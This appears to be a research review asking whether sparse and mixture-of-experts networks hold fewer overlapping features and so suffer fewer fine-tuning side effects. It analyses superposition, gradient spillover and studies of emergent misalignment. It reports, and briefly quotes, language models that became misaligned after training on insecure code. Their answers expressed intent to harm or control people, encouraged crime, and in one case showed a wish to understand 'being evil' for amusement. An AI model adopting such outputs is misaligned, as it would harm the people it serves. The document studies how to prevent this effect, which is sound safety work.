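# Do sparse and modular neural networks share fewer features, and does training them cause fewer side effects?

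## What feature sharing is, and how architecture might reduce it

Training a neural network to do one thing often changes how it does other things. A change in behaviour that the training data did not target is a *collateral change*. If the network loses an earlier skill this way, researchers call it *forgetting*. One suspected cause is that the same neurons and weights serve many purposes, so adjusting them for one disturbs the others. If so, a network whose parts each serve fewer purposes should be easier to modify without side effects. Some existing designs might produce such networks.

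A much-studied side effect of training is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after a language model trains on narrow harmful data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI with the chat model GPT-4o. They trained the model on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a generated insecure answer. They then asked it 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged crime. Training on correct answers to the same requests had no such effect.

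The damage is partial. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a wider set of 48. The misalignment largely disappears when the same vulnerable code is presented as material for a security course, so the code cannot be the only cause. Smaller models show the effect too. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-2 2B on insecure code and asked it for its wish, and it answered that it wished to understand "being evil" and use that for its own amusement.

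### Features, units and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "inside a quoted string" or "written in French". The term is hard to define exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that people can understand. They settled for a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

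The components that hold features are called *units*. The smallest are weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Larger units can be as big as whole subnetworks. For each input to the network, every neuron in a layer outputs a number called its activation, and these numbers together form a vector. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of these vectors, so that an active feature adds a multiple of its direction to the layer's vector.

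A layer of two neurons has two dimensions, so it can represent at most two features with directions at right angles to each other. It can store more features if their directions overlap. Storing more features than dimensions is called *superposition*, and Minegishi and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that stores six features in two neurons.

For example, the six directions could be spaced 60° apart around a circle, each with length 1, and each feature could be either on or off. A later layer can detect whether a feature is on by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's direction. When only feature 1 is on, its reading is 1. The other five features are off, but the readings are 0.5 for its two neighbours, −0.5 for the next two, and −1 for the opposite feature. This effect of one feature on another, through overlapping directions or weights, is called *interference*.

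A network can filter out much of this interference. If it subtracts 0.5 from every reading, sets negative results to zero, and doubles the rest, the reading for feature 1 is 1 again and the other five are 0. The filter works when only one feature is on. But if features 1 and 3 are on together, their directions add up to the direction of feature 2, so the network detects feature 2, which is off, and misses features 1 and 3.

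No arrangement of the directions can remove the overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound on it. For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. For six features in two dimensions the bound is 12, which the even circle attains. Only fewer features or more dimensions can lower it. The overlap is usually less severe than in this two-dimensional example, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer thousands of neurons wide can hold a great many features with only slight interference between any two.

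The idea predates the 2022 paper. Arora and colleagues had suggested that the vector for a word with several senses is a sum of one vector per sense, and people who studied image networks had found neurons that respond to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues added a network small enough that they could observe superposition directly. It compresses a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx*, then tries to rebuild the list as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and *b* is a learned offset. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

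They gave it five features and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing an extra feature lowers the error when that feature occurs but raises it through interference. Rare features seldom occur together, so their interference adds little error. Without the ReLU, storing extra features never reduces the overall error. From this the group conjectured that ordinary networks are noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, but warned that it was very unclear how far the toy results would carry over.

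In the six-feature example, a neuron whose axis lies along direction 1 responds positively to features 1, 2 and 6. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*, and one that responds to a single feature is *monosemantic*. Elhage and colleagues thought monosemantic neurons were rare in large language models, though some later researchers doubt that the typical neuron is so polysemantic.

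A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features with perpendicular directions, each aligned with its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere with each other. Counting the features on a neuron and measuring the overlap between directions can therefore give different answers about the same network.

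Both measurements need a list of features, which only the designer of a toy network has. For trained language models, researchers estimate the list, often with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This estimate can be misleading, for instance when the autoencoder splits one feature into several.

### The residual stream and fine-tuning

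Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Some layers move information between tokens, and others consist of neurons that process each token separately. Every layer takes its input from a running vector called the *residual stream* and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The coordinates of this vector are called *residual channels*.

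Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Features would therefore have to overlap in the stream even if every neuron were monosemantic.

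*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. At each step, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the current examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The calculation doesn't include inputs outside the dataset unless the developer adds a term for them. *LoRA*, a popular variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them.

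### Three architectural remedies

A *dense* model uses all its weights on every token, and nearly all of them are nonzero. Each proposed remedy removes a different one of these properties.

*Weight sparsity* restricts connections by setting most weights to exactly zero. In the sparsest transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few residual channels. If a concept were spread over many channels, any neuron that used it would need many connections, so training favours keeping each concept in one place. Weight sparsity also makes individual channels matter. In a dense transformer, one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour, so a single channel need not represent anything.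 Doing this to a weight-sparse model would make its zero weights nonzero, so its channels are not interchangeable with rotated ones.

*Activation sparsity* restricts how many neurons are active on any one input. A simple way to achieve it is to add a penalty to the training error proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. A feature of strength 1 that lies along one neuron's axis adds 1 to this sum, while the same feature halfway between two axes adds about 1.41, so the penalty pushes features onto single neurons. It also removes features that reduce the error too little to offset it. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks this way, but this increased the error. However, limiting how many neurons fire at once doesn't limit how many features can activate a given neuron. For example, a neuron could be silent on 99% of inputs and respond to six unrelated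 features on the rest.

In practice, models often combine sparse weights with sparse activations. Gao and colleagues also allow only about one in four activations to be nonzero, so an effect in their models may not come from the missing connections alone.

A *mixture of experts* restricts which subnetworks run. It replaces a layer of neurons with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a *router*. The router is a small learned component that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The share of experts that run is the model's *routing sparsity*. A smaller share means a sparser layer, so a layer that uses 8 of 128 experts per token is sparser than one that uses 2 of 8.

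The argument that experts should reduce superposition also comes from Elhage and colleagues. They reasoned that most neurons are useful only in particular contexts. Neurons for German, for example, aren't useful on French text. A dense network computes every neuron anyway, so it is efficient to use otherwise idle neurons for other features. A mixture of experts skips the idle blocks, so if only one in *k* runs, it can have *k* times as many neurons for about the same computation. A feature could then have its own neuron with little extra computation. They therefore expected less superposition in these models.

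Each expert, however, is a smaller ordinary dense network. Gao and colleagues class mixtures of experts as "weight-dense" because almost all of their weights are nonzero. The design doesn't prevent a neuron inside an expert from holding several features. It can reduce feature sharing only by providing more neurons in total or by having the router give each expert a narrower range of tokens. If the router sends all kinds of tokens to every expert, only the larger number of neurons can help. The experts also write into the same residual stream.

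### Two claims to keep apart

The hope that training sparse and modular networks will cause fewer side effects depends on two claims. The *sharing claim* is that weight sparsity, activation sparsity or experts put fewer features on each unit. The *side-effect claim* is that further training causes less collateral change when each unit has fewer features.

A researcher can test the sharing claim without fine-tuning, by training networks of different designs and estimating how many features each unit holds. The result may depend on which unit is measured, because an expert might hold fewer features than a dense layer even if each of its neurons holds as many as a neuron in the dense layer. To test the side-effect claim, a researcher has to fine-tune networks that differ in how much they share features, and measure behaviour that the fine-tuning data did not target.

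Sparse and modular networks could share fewer features without having fewer side effects from training, for example if most side effects pass through the residual stream and reducing sharing among neurons does nothing to prevent them. A sparse network might also show few side effects for reasons unrelated to sharing, such as fine-tuning changing fewer of its weights or the network learning the new task less well. A good comparison has to rule out these explanations.

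### Overlapping features and common features

Two tasks can depend on the same unit because unrelated features happen to overlap there, or because both tasks use the same feature, which we call a *common feature*. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) makes a closely related distinction, using an example from neuroscience in which neurons represent coloured shapes. One possible code has a neuron for "green" and a neuron for "square", and a green square activates both. A green circle also activates the "green" neuron, because it has the same colour. Another code represents each coloured shape as an arbitrary pattern across four neurons, much as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. In this code, two coloured shapes may activate the same neuron even though they have neither colour nor shape in common.

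Suppose someone trains a network to treat green squares differently, and this alters the neurons that green squares activate. The change can spread to green circles and red squares with the first code, and to whatever shapes share patterns with green squares with the four-neuron code. In a language model whose features are unknown, an observer would see only that training on one thing had changed another.

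Architecture should affect these two cases differently. Unrelated features overlap because the network lacks room to separate them, so with more neurons or experts they can move apart without harming either task. But even if a common feature had a perfectly monosemantic neuron to itself, changing it for one task would still affect every other task that uses it. To keep the tasks apart, the network would have to learn a separate copy of the feature for each, and ordinary training puts little pressure on it to do so, because a single copy improves with examples from all the tasks. People want networks to have common features for the same reason, since what is learned from one case can then help with another.

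Researchers have offered both kinds of explanation for emergent misalignment. Minegishi and colleagues attribute it to overlap between features of insecure code and harmful features, whereas Wang and colleagues point to "misaligned persona" features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) count the persona account among the leading explanations in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. If that account is right, a model without superposition could still become malicious after training on insecure code.

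## Why an update to one feature should change others

For a single layer, the side-effect claim follows from simple algebra. When training adjusts the weights for one input, the outputs for other inputs change in proportion to how much their activations overlap with those of the first. A similar rule applies to whole networks, but it has more terms, and sparsity removes only some of those terms. Experiments that test this rule provide evidence about side effects but not about feature sharing, because they don't compare how many features different architectures put on each unit.

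### A single linear layer

Consider a layer with one output *y*, which multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up the results, so that *y* = *w*·*x*. Let *g* be the error gradient at the output, meaning the rate at which the error grows as *y* grows. Raising a weight slightly raises *y* in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies, so the gradient of the error with respect to the weights is *gx*. Gradient descent takes a step of size η in the opposite direction:

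Δ*w* = −η*gx*

The layer uses the same weights for every other input. On a second input *x*′, its output therefore changes by

Δ*y*′ = Δ*w*·*x*′ = −η(*x*·*x*′)*g*

The dot product *x*·*x*′ measures how much the two inputs overlap. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Minegishi and colleagues call this kind of unintended change *gradient spillover*.

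Suppose that η = 0.1 and *g* = 1, and that the layer reads from four neurons. A step on *x* then changes the output on *x* itself by −0.1. The change on *x*′ depends on the two patterns of activation:

| Type of code | Activations for *x* | Activations for *x*′ | Overlap | Change on *x*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, overlapping | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Dense, at right angles | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 |
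| Sparse, no shared neuron | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse, one shared neuron | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The number of weights two inputs share doesn't determine how much of an update for one carries over to the other. When two sparse codes share one active neuron, half the change carries over, the same as for the overlapping dense codes. When two dense codes are at right angles, none of it does, even though both inputs use all four weights, because the effects of the four weight changes cancel.

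In larger layers, sparse codes seldom share neurons. If each input activates 10 of 10,000 neurons at random and with equal strength, about one pair of inputs in 100 shares a neuron, and such a pair usually overlaps by 0.1. With dense codes that have random signs, nearly every pair overlaps slightly, typically by about 0.01. The average squared overlap is about 0.0001 in both cases, which is close to Shi and colleagues' lower bound when codes far outnumber neurons. Sparsity therefore concentrates the spillover on a few pairs without reducing the total. This helps if the inputs that share neurons should change together.

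Sometimes they ought to. If *x*′ needs the same correction as *x*, the same formula describes useful generalization.

### Whole networks

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives the corresponding rule for a whole network. After a small training step on one input, the model's log-probabilities on another input change by approximately the product of three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction and the target on the training example. The second depends only on the model's current prediction for the other input. The third, which replaces *x*·*x*′, is the product of the network's gradients on the two inputs. For a single output, this is the sum, over all the weights, of the output's sensitivity to each weight on the first input multiplied by its sensitivity to the same weight on the second. A weight contributes only if the output depends on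 it for both inputs, and contributions of opposite sign cancel.

A small network that classifies handwritten digits illustrates the rule. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for a 9 that looks similar, but hardly affects images that look different. Over many steps these effects add up, and the network gives images of a 4 extra probability of being a 9.

When a network trains on one input, each layer's contribution to the change in its output on another depends on how much the two inputs' activations and gradients overlap at that layer. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, use the fact that the gradient of a linear layer's weights is a sum, over tokens, of incoming activations multiplied by error gradients at the layer's output. For one token from each input, the layer's contribution is therefore (*x*·*x*′)(*δ*·*δ*′), where *x*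 is the incoming activation and *δ* records how the final output depends on each of the layer's outputs. So even two inputs with identical activations don't affect each other through a layer if their final answers depend on different outputs of that layer.

The rule is exact only for infinitesimal steps, and fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of larger ones, but the rule still has some predictive power. Nadaf fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, and used the gradients to calculate how far the first step should shift it towards misaligned answers on each of 75 groups of prompts. These predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts at checkpoints up to step 375. However, most of this correlation arose because answers to some prompts are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data.

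Near-zero activations protect weights much less under Adam than under plain gradient descent. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. In Nadaf's calculation, the first Adam step keeps only the sign of each gradient, so a weight whose input neuron is barely active moves as far as one whose input neuron is very active. A weight with a gradient of exactly zero still doesn't move.

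### What sparsity removes and what stays shared

In a weight-sparse network, spillover cannot pass through a missing connection. But a weight of zero can still have a nonzero gradient, so ordinary fine-tuning would create many of the missing connections. LoRA would too, because its low-rank additions generally change every entry of a weight matrix. To keep the network sparse, the developer has to hold the zeros fixed. Any input can still use the remaining connections.

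Activation sparsity removes different terms for each pair of inputs. If a neuron outputs exactly zero for an input, its outgoing weights have zero gradient on that input, and with a ReLU, so do its incoming weights. A layer of such neurons can pass spillover between two inputs only through neurons active on both.

In a mixture of experts, an expert that doesn't run on a token gets no gradient from it, so two tokens with no experts in common cannot affect each other through expert weights. But fine-tuning uses many tokens. If a router chose 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, a given expert would have only about a 0.2% chance of never running in 100 tokens. Real routers don't choose at random, so the protection depends on how much the experts used for the new data differ from those used for the skills one wants to keep.

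In all of these designs, every token also uses other shared parts of the model, including the attention layers, the token embeddings and the final output layer. The residual stream has no weights, but overlap between features in it affects how much an update to the weights that read it changes other features. In a mixture of experts, the router is also shared. A slight change to the router's weights can send an unrelated token to a different expert and change the output abruptly, which the formula for small, smooth changes doesn't capture. A developer can freeze all these shared parts during fine-tuning, but the model then has fewer ways to learn the new task.

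### Early experiments on forgetting

*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) proposed that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between representations. A look-up table stores each item separately, so learning one item never erases another, but it cannot generalize. A network that spreads every item over all its neurons generalizes well but forgets badly. French looked for a compromise in which each input strongly activates a few neurons.

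The method, called activation sharpening, slightly raises the activations of the *k* most active neurons in the hidden layer, lowers the others, and adjusts the weights to match. French tested it on a network with eight hidden neurons. The network learned eleven associations and then a new one. French then counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. The network needed 330 cycles on average without sharpening, 81 with one sharpened neuron, 53 with two, and 175 with three. Sharpening four or five neurons gave no benefit. The overlap between representations followed roughly the same pattern.

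French changed the overlap and observed the effect on forgetting, which is better evidence than a correlation between existing networks. But relearning time is an indirect measure, and sharpening might have sped up relearning for other reasons. French's explanation was that backpropagation makes only small changes to weights attached to nearly inactive neurons, which is true of plain gradient descent but not of Adam's first step.

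French (1994), in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, found a case in which sparse codes made forgetting worse. French trained two networks with ten hidden neurons each, one ordinary and one with two sharpened neurons, to identify the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes. The networks then learned ten invented members who voted like one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. When French retrained both networks on the original 50, the one with sharpened neurons took longer to relearn them.

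The cause was the same as for the sparse codes that share a neuron in the table above. French's measure of overlap took the smaller of the two activations at each neuron and averaged these over the layer, so neurons that were inactive for both parties lowered the average. For (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0), it gives 0.18. Adding 96 inactive neurons would reduce it to 0.007, although half of any change made for one code would still carry over to the other. In the voting network, both parties relied on the same few active neurons, and when one neuron's weights changed, few others could compensate.

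French concluded that codes should be both well separated and spread over many neurons, like the dense codes at right angles. A second method designed to produce such codes cut retraining time on the voting data by more than half. It also avoided the capacity limit of very sparse codes, since a layer of ten neurons has only ten distinct codes if only one neuron can be active at a time.

### Feature overlap and emergent misalignment

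Minegishi and colleagues apply a similar argument to emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code, they assume, pushes a model's activation vector by some amount α along the direction *d*<sub>target</sub> of an insecure-code feature. The reading for another feature *j*, with direction *d*<sub>j</sub>, then changes by

Δ*f*<sub>j</sub> ≈ α⟨*d*<sub>j</sub>, *d*<sub>target</sub>⟩

where the brackets denote the dot product. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a fifth of the push reaches feature *j*. When *j* is a feature of toxic text, training on code could in this way make the model more toxic.

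This derivation starts from a change in the activations and doesn't show how a change in the weights would produce it. It doesn't explain why the push should also occur when a user mentions being bored, which has nothing to do with code. Later layers might filter out a weak push, much as they filter out other interference.

To test the idea, the group fine-tuned five models with LoRA, once on insecure code and once on secure code. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning. Using published sparse autoencoders, the group selected the 100 features most strongly associated with insecure code, with secure code and with toxic text. They averaged the highest cosine similarities between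 the code features and the toxic ones.

| Model | Secure–toxic similarity | Insecure–toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

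The prediction holds within each model. Insecure-code features are closer to toxic features than secure-code features are, and training on insecure code causes more misaligned answers. Incorrect advice gives similar results. In Gemma-2 2B, the features of incorrect health, career and legal advice had similarities to toxic features of 0.254, 0.270 and 0.280, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice. Training on the incorrect advice produced 297, 419 and 347 misaligned answers, while training on the correct advice produced at most 41.

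The evidence is much weaker between models. Similarity and misalignment fall together across the three Gemma models, but size may explain both. Misaligned answers after *secure* code also fall, from 56 to 0, although the secure–toxic similarity hardly changes. The pattern does not hold outside the Gemma family. Llama has the highest insecure–toxic similarity of the five models but a middling number of misaligned answers. Gemma-2 2B gave more misaligned answers after secure code than Llama did after insecure code. Across all five models, the correlation between insecure–toxic similarity and misaligned answers after insecure code is only 0.03. Measurement may explain some of this, since the autoencoders differ between families and the one for gpt-oss-20b covers a single layer.

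Of the five models, only gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts, and its count after training on insecure code was the second highest. So having experts did not prevent emergent misalignment. But gpt-oss-20b differs from the other models in too many ways for us to tell whether its experts made the problem better or worse.

The similarities may also reflect shared features. To find the insecure-code features, the group asked each model to classify code as insecure or secure and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. Some of the selected features might therefore represent a general judgement that something is bad, which toxic text could activate too. A feature on both lists would have a similarity of 1 with itself, and the group doesn't report excluding such cases.

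The group also used similarity to filter a training mixture of secure and insecure code, removing the half of the examples whose activations were most similar to toxic features. Misaligned answers from Gemma-2 2B fell 34.5%, from 87 to 57. Removing half at random left 84, and removing examples that a language model judged dangerous left 59. In Gemma-2 9B, filtering by similarity reduced the count from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced it to 53.

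The filter may be useful in practice, but its success is weak evidence about the mechanism. Removing the insecure examples would reduce misalignment under any theory, and a filter based on toxic features would tend to find them. After filtering, the smaller model still gave 57 misaligned answers, almost the same number as the 56 it gave after training on secure code alone.

### Would more capacity separate these features?

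Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure-code features lie near toxic ones because the two appear together in text. People who discuss careless coding practices on informal forums, for example, often use crude or hostile language. The group also trained toy networks, in which features that occurred together ended up with neighbouring directions.

If this explanation is right, extra neurons or experts might not separate the features. A toy network that only has to reconstruct its inputs gains nothing from the overlap, so with enough dimensions it could put the features at right angles. But a language model has to predict text, and if hostile language is more likely near insecure code, the model can predict better when the feature for one partly activates the feature for the other. The model would then have learned the overlap from its data, and even a model with more room could have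 reason to keep it. Minegishi and colleagues did not test this.

### Overlap between prompts

Fine-tuning on code can change a model's answer to the question about boredom only if the two prompts share enough of the network. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overlap in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned with LoRA on insecure code or risky financial advice. Before fine-tuning, they found the 128 main directions along which the activations for the training prompts varied. They then calculated how much of the activation for each test prompt lay in the space spanned by these directions. The test prompts were 320 harmful requests or 1,414 ordinary user questions, depending on the experiment.

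After fine-tuning, the group checked whether each test prompt's activations had shifted in the same directions as those of the training prompts. At the last token, in a middle layer, the overlap before training explained 84% of the variation in how well the shifts matched, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. This fits the algebra well, since inputs that overlap should move together. But the overlap before training explained only 26% of the variation in the final layer, and 25% or less when the group averaged activations over the whole prompt.

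The result concerns the direction of a shift in activations, which may or may not make an answer harmful. A separate analysis used a test prompt's activations before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards, and accounted for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation. Both analyses used only Qwen models and looked at one layer at a time. They also can't separate the two kinds of sharing, since two requests for advice could overlap simply because both have the feature "request for advice".

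Zhang and colleagues also compared different learning-rate schedules on the financial advice. Runs that fitted the training data better generally had worse alignment scores, with a correlation of about 0.84 between training error and alignment on the harmful requests. A fair comparison of sparse and dense networks would therefore require training both to the same error.

### Why correlations are not enough

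Gradients are a more direct measure than features or prompts. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They calculated how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples matched those of the models' own harmful answers. An insecure example matched better than a secure one (chance would be 50%) 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Both models had already learned to produce insecure code and harmful answers, so the match could be a result of the training as much as a cause of the misalignment.

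Nadaf's measurements at the very first training step avoid this problem, but the results are less clear. The cosine similarity between the training step and a shift towards misaligned answers was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, and 0.0316 for insecure code that no longer matched its prompts. When Nadaf compared the same code with and without an educational purpose, the version without one pushed about 7% harder towards misalignment. Gradient alignment thus reflects something about the intent behind the data, but it would be a poor way to identify dangerous data across topics.

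Nadaf identified directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, so the intervention blocked the trained behavior along with its side effect. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted a small set of weights identified using one kind of harmful data, then fine-tuned the model on another kind. Emergent misalignment decreased, which suggests that different kinds of harmful training act partly through the same weights.

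Both interventions show that shared parts of a model matter, but not whether those parts hold different features that overlap or features used in common. Minegishi and colleagues call their own analysis "primarily correlational" and say it lacks an experiment that moves features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes. One way to do this would be to train otherwise similar networks with different amounts of overlap.

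## Toy networks: does splitting a network into experts reduce overlap?

In toy networks with known features, researchers can calculate overlap directly from the weights. Splitting a layer into experts reduces overlap in these networks, but it also makes them less accurate than unsplit networks of the same total size. These results address the claim about shared features. On side effects, a few toy studies have measured forgetting, but none measured both overlap and forgetting across different architectures.

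### An autoencoder made of experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extends the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of feature values and then rebuilds it. Each feature is independently set to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

In the extended version, every expert is a small autoencoder with its own weights. The router scores the experts by multiplying the input by a learned matrix, and the *k* highest-scoring experts run. Each one compresses the whole input and reconstructs every feature, and the output is the average of their reconstructions, weighted by the scores. Routing is easier here than in a language model because the router receives the uncompressed input, in which every feature has its own entry. A language model's router receives the residual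 stream, where features overlap.

The group's measure of how much room a feature has is its *dimensionality*:

*D*<sub>i</sub> = |*W*<sub>i</sub>|² / Σ<sub>j</sub>(*Ŵ*<sub>i</sub>·*W*<sub>j</sub>)²

Here *W*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i* within one expert, and *Ŵ*<sub>i</sub> is the same direction scaled to length 1. The numerator is the squared length of *W*<sub>i</sub>, which measures how strongly the expert represents the feature. The denominator adds up the squared projections of all the features, including feature *i* itself, onto *Ŵ*<sub>i</sub>. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and an unlearned feature has 0. For six directions spaced 60° apart in a plane, the squared projections add up to 3, so each feature has a third of a dimension.

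A feature can have low dimensionality and still be easy to read. Two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension each have a dimensionality of one half. If both are rare, a ReLU can recover them almost perfectly, although Shi and colleagues note that any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

To compare whole models, the group calculated the number of *features per dimension*:

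(1/*k*) Σ<sub>e</sub> *p*<sub>e</sub> |*W*<sup>e</sup>|² / *m*

For each expert *e*, |*W*<sup>e</sup>|² is the sum of the squared lengths of its feature directions. A fully represented feature has a length of about 1, so this sum is roughly the number of features that the expert stores. Dividing by *m*, the expert's number of dimensions, gives the features per dimension, which is 3 for the six features in a plane. The rest of the formula averages over the experts, weighting each by how much the router uses it (*p*<sub>e</sub>). A result above 1 indicates superposition.

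The group calls features "monosemantic" when they overlap little, so its results concern superposition and not how many features each neuron responds to.

### Less overlap but more error

In one example, the data had 20 features, each active 10% of the time, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A dense model with six dimensions represented 10 of them. A model with three two-dimensional experts, only one of which ran on each input, represented eight. Features in different experts could not interfere, because those experts never ran together. Features in the same expert still could, and some did, because the eight features had only six dimensions between them.

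However, about 61% of these inputs contain two or more active features. If those features are in different experts, the expert that runs can rebuild only some of them, while a dense model can rebuild them all with some interference. Experts could avoid this by storing copies of the same features. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an extreme version, with a dedicated expert for every possible combination of active features. It has no superposition, but with 100 features, five active at a time, it would need about 75 million experts.

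The main comparison used 100 equally important features and gave each model 20 dimensions in total.

| Model | Dimensions per expert | Dimensions active per input | Share of experts active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | 20 | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| 10 experts | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 25% |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards one as the number of experts rose. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports a similar difference between experts and dense layers in trained language models.

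At equal total size, the dense model also had the lowest reconstruction error at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. This counts against Chaudhari and colleagues' suggestion that experts may make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance. However, the dense model used four or five times as many dimensions on each input. In smaller experiments that equalized the active dimensions instead, adding experts lowered the error.

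Why overlap fell as the number of experts rose is less clear. The share of active experts hardly changed, so the result isn't evidence about routing sparsity, although the group presents it that way. The experts also became smaller, and a one-dimensional expert has little room to store extra features, with or without a router, because a single dimension has only two opposite directions. The router and the experts' offsets also add parameters, so the 20-expert model has nearly three times as many total parameters as the dense one.

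The formula may exaggerate the trend, because the group describes *p*<sub>e</sub> both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average score after rescaling. The probabilities add up to *k*, so dividing by *k* gives a correct average. The rescaled scores already add up to 1, so dividing them by *k* would make the figure for the 20-expert model a fifth of its correct value. The four-expert model had *k* = 1, so its advantage over the dense model doesn't depend on which definition the group used.

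### Gradual transitions

Elhage and colleagues had also trained dense networks with two features but only one dimension, varying how rare the features were and how important the second one was. Depending on these settings, the network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were abrupt, like phase changes in physics. The group found this hopeful because it suggested that superposition could disappear completely under the right conditions.

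Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the experiment with two or three features and up to as many experts as features, adding a term to the training error to keep all the experts in use. The transitions were again abrupt in the dense networks but became more gradual with more experts. In some of these models, when features were absent roughly 50% to 70% of the time, small changes in the settings switched the outcome back and forth.

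This is weak evidence that experts remove the phase change. Each expert was as large as the whole dense network, so two experts had twice the total capacity. With two features and two one-dimensional experts, each feature could have its own dimension. Some of the irregularity may also be noise, since training was less stable with more experts.

### How experts divide the features

The router's starting weights largely determined which features an expert stored without overlap. In a network with 20 features and four experts of five dimensions, the researchers initially set the router to send the five most important features to the first expert, the next five to the second, and so on. After training, the first expert stored four of its five features without overlap, and the other experts stored none of theirs without overlap. When the researchers assigned features to experts at random, each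 expert stored only the most important feature or features assigned to it without overlap. When all the features were equally important, they all overlapped, but the ones an expert had started with overlapped somewhat less.

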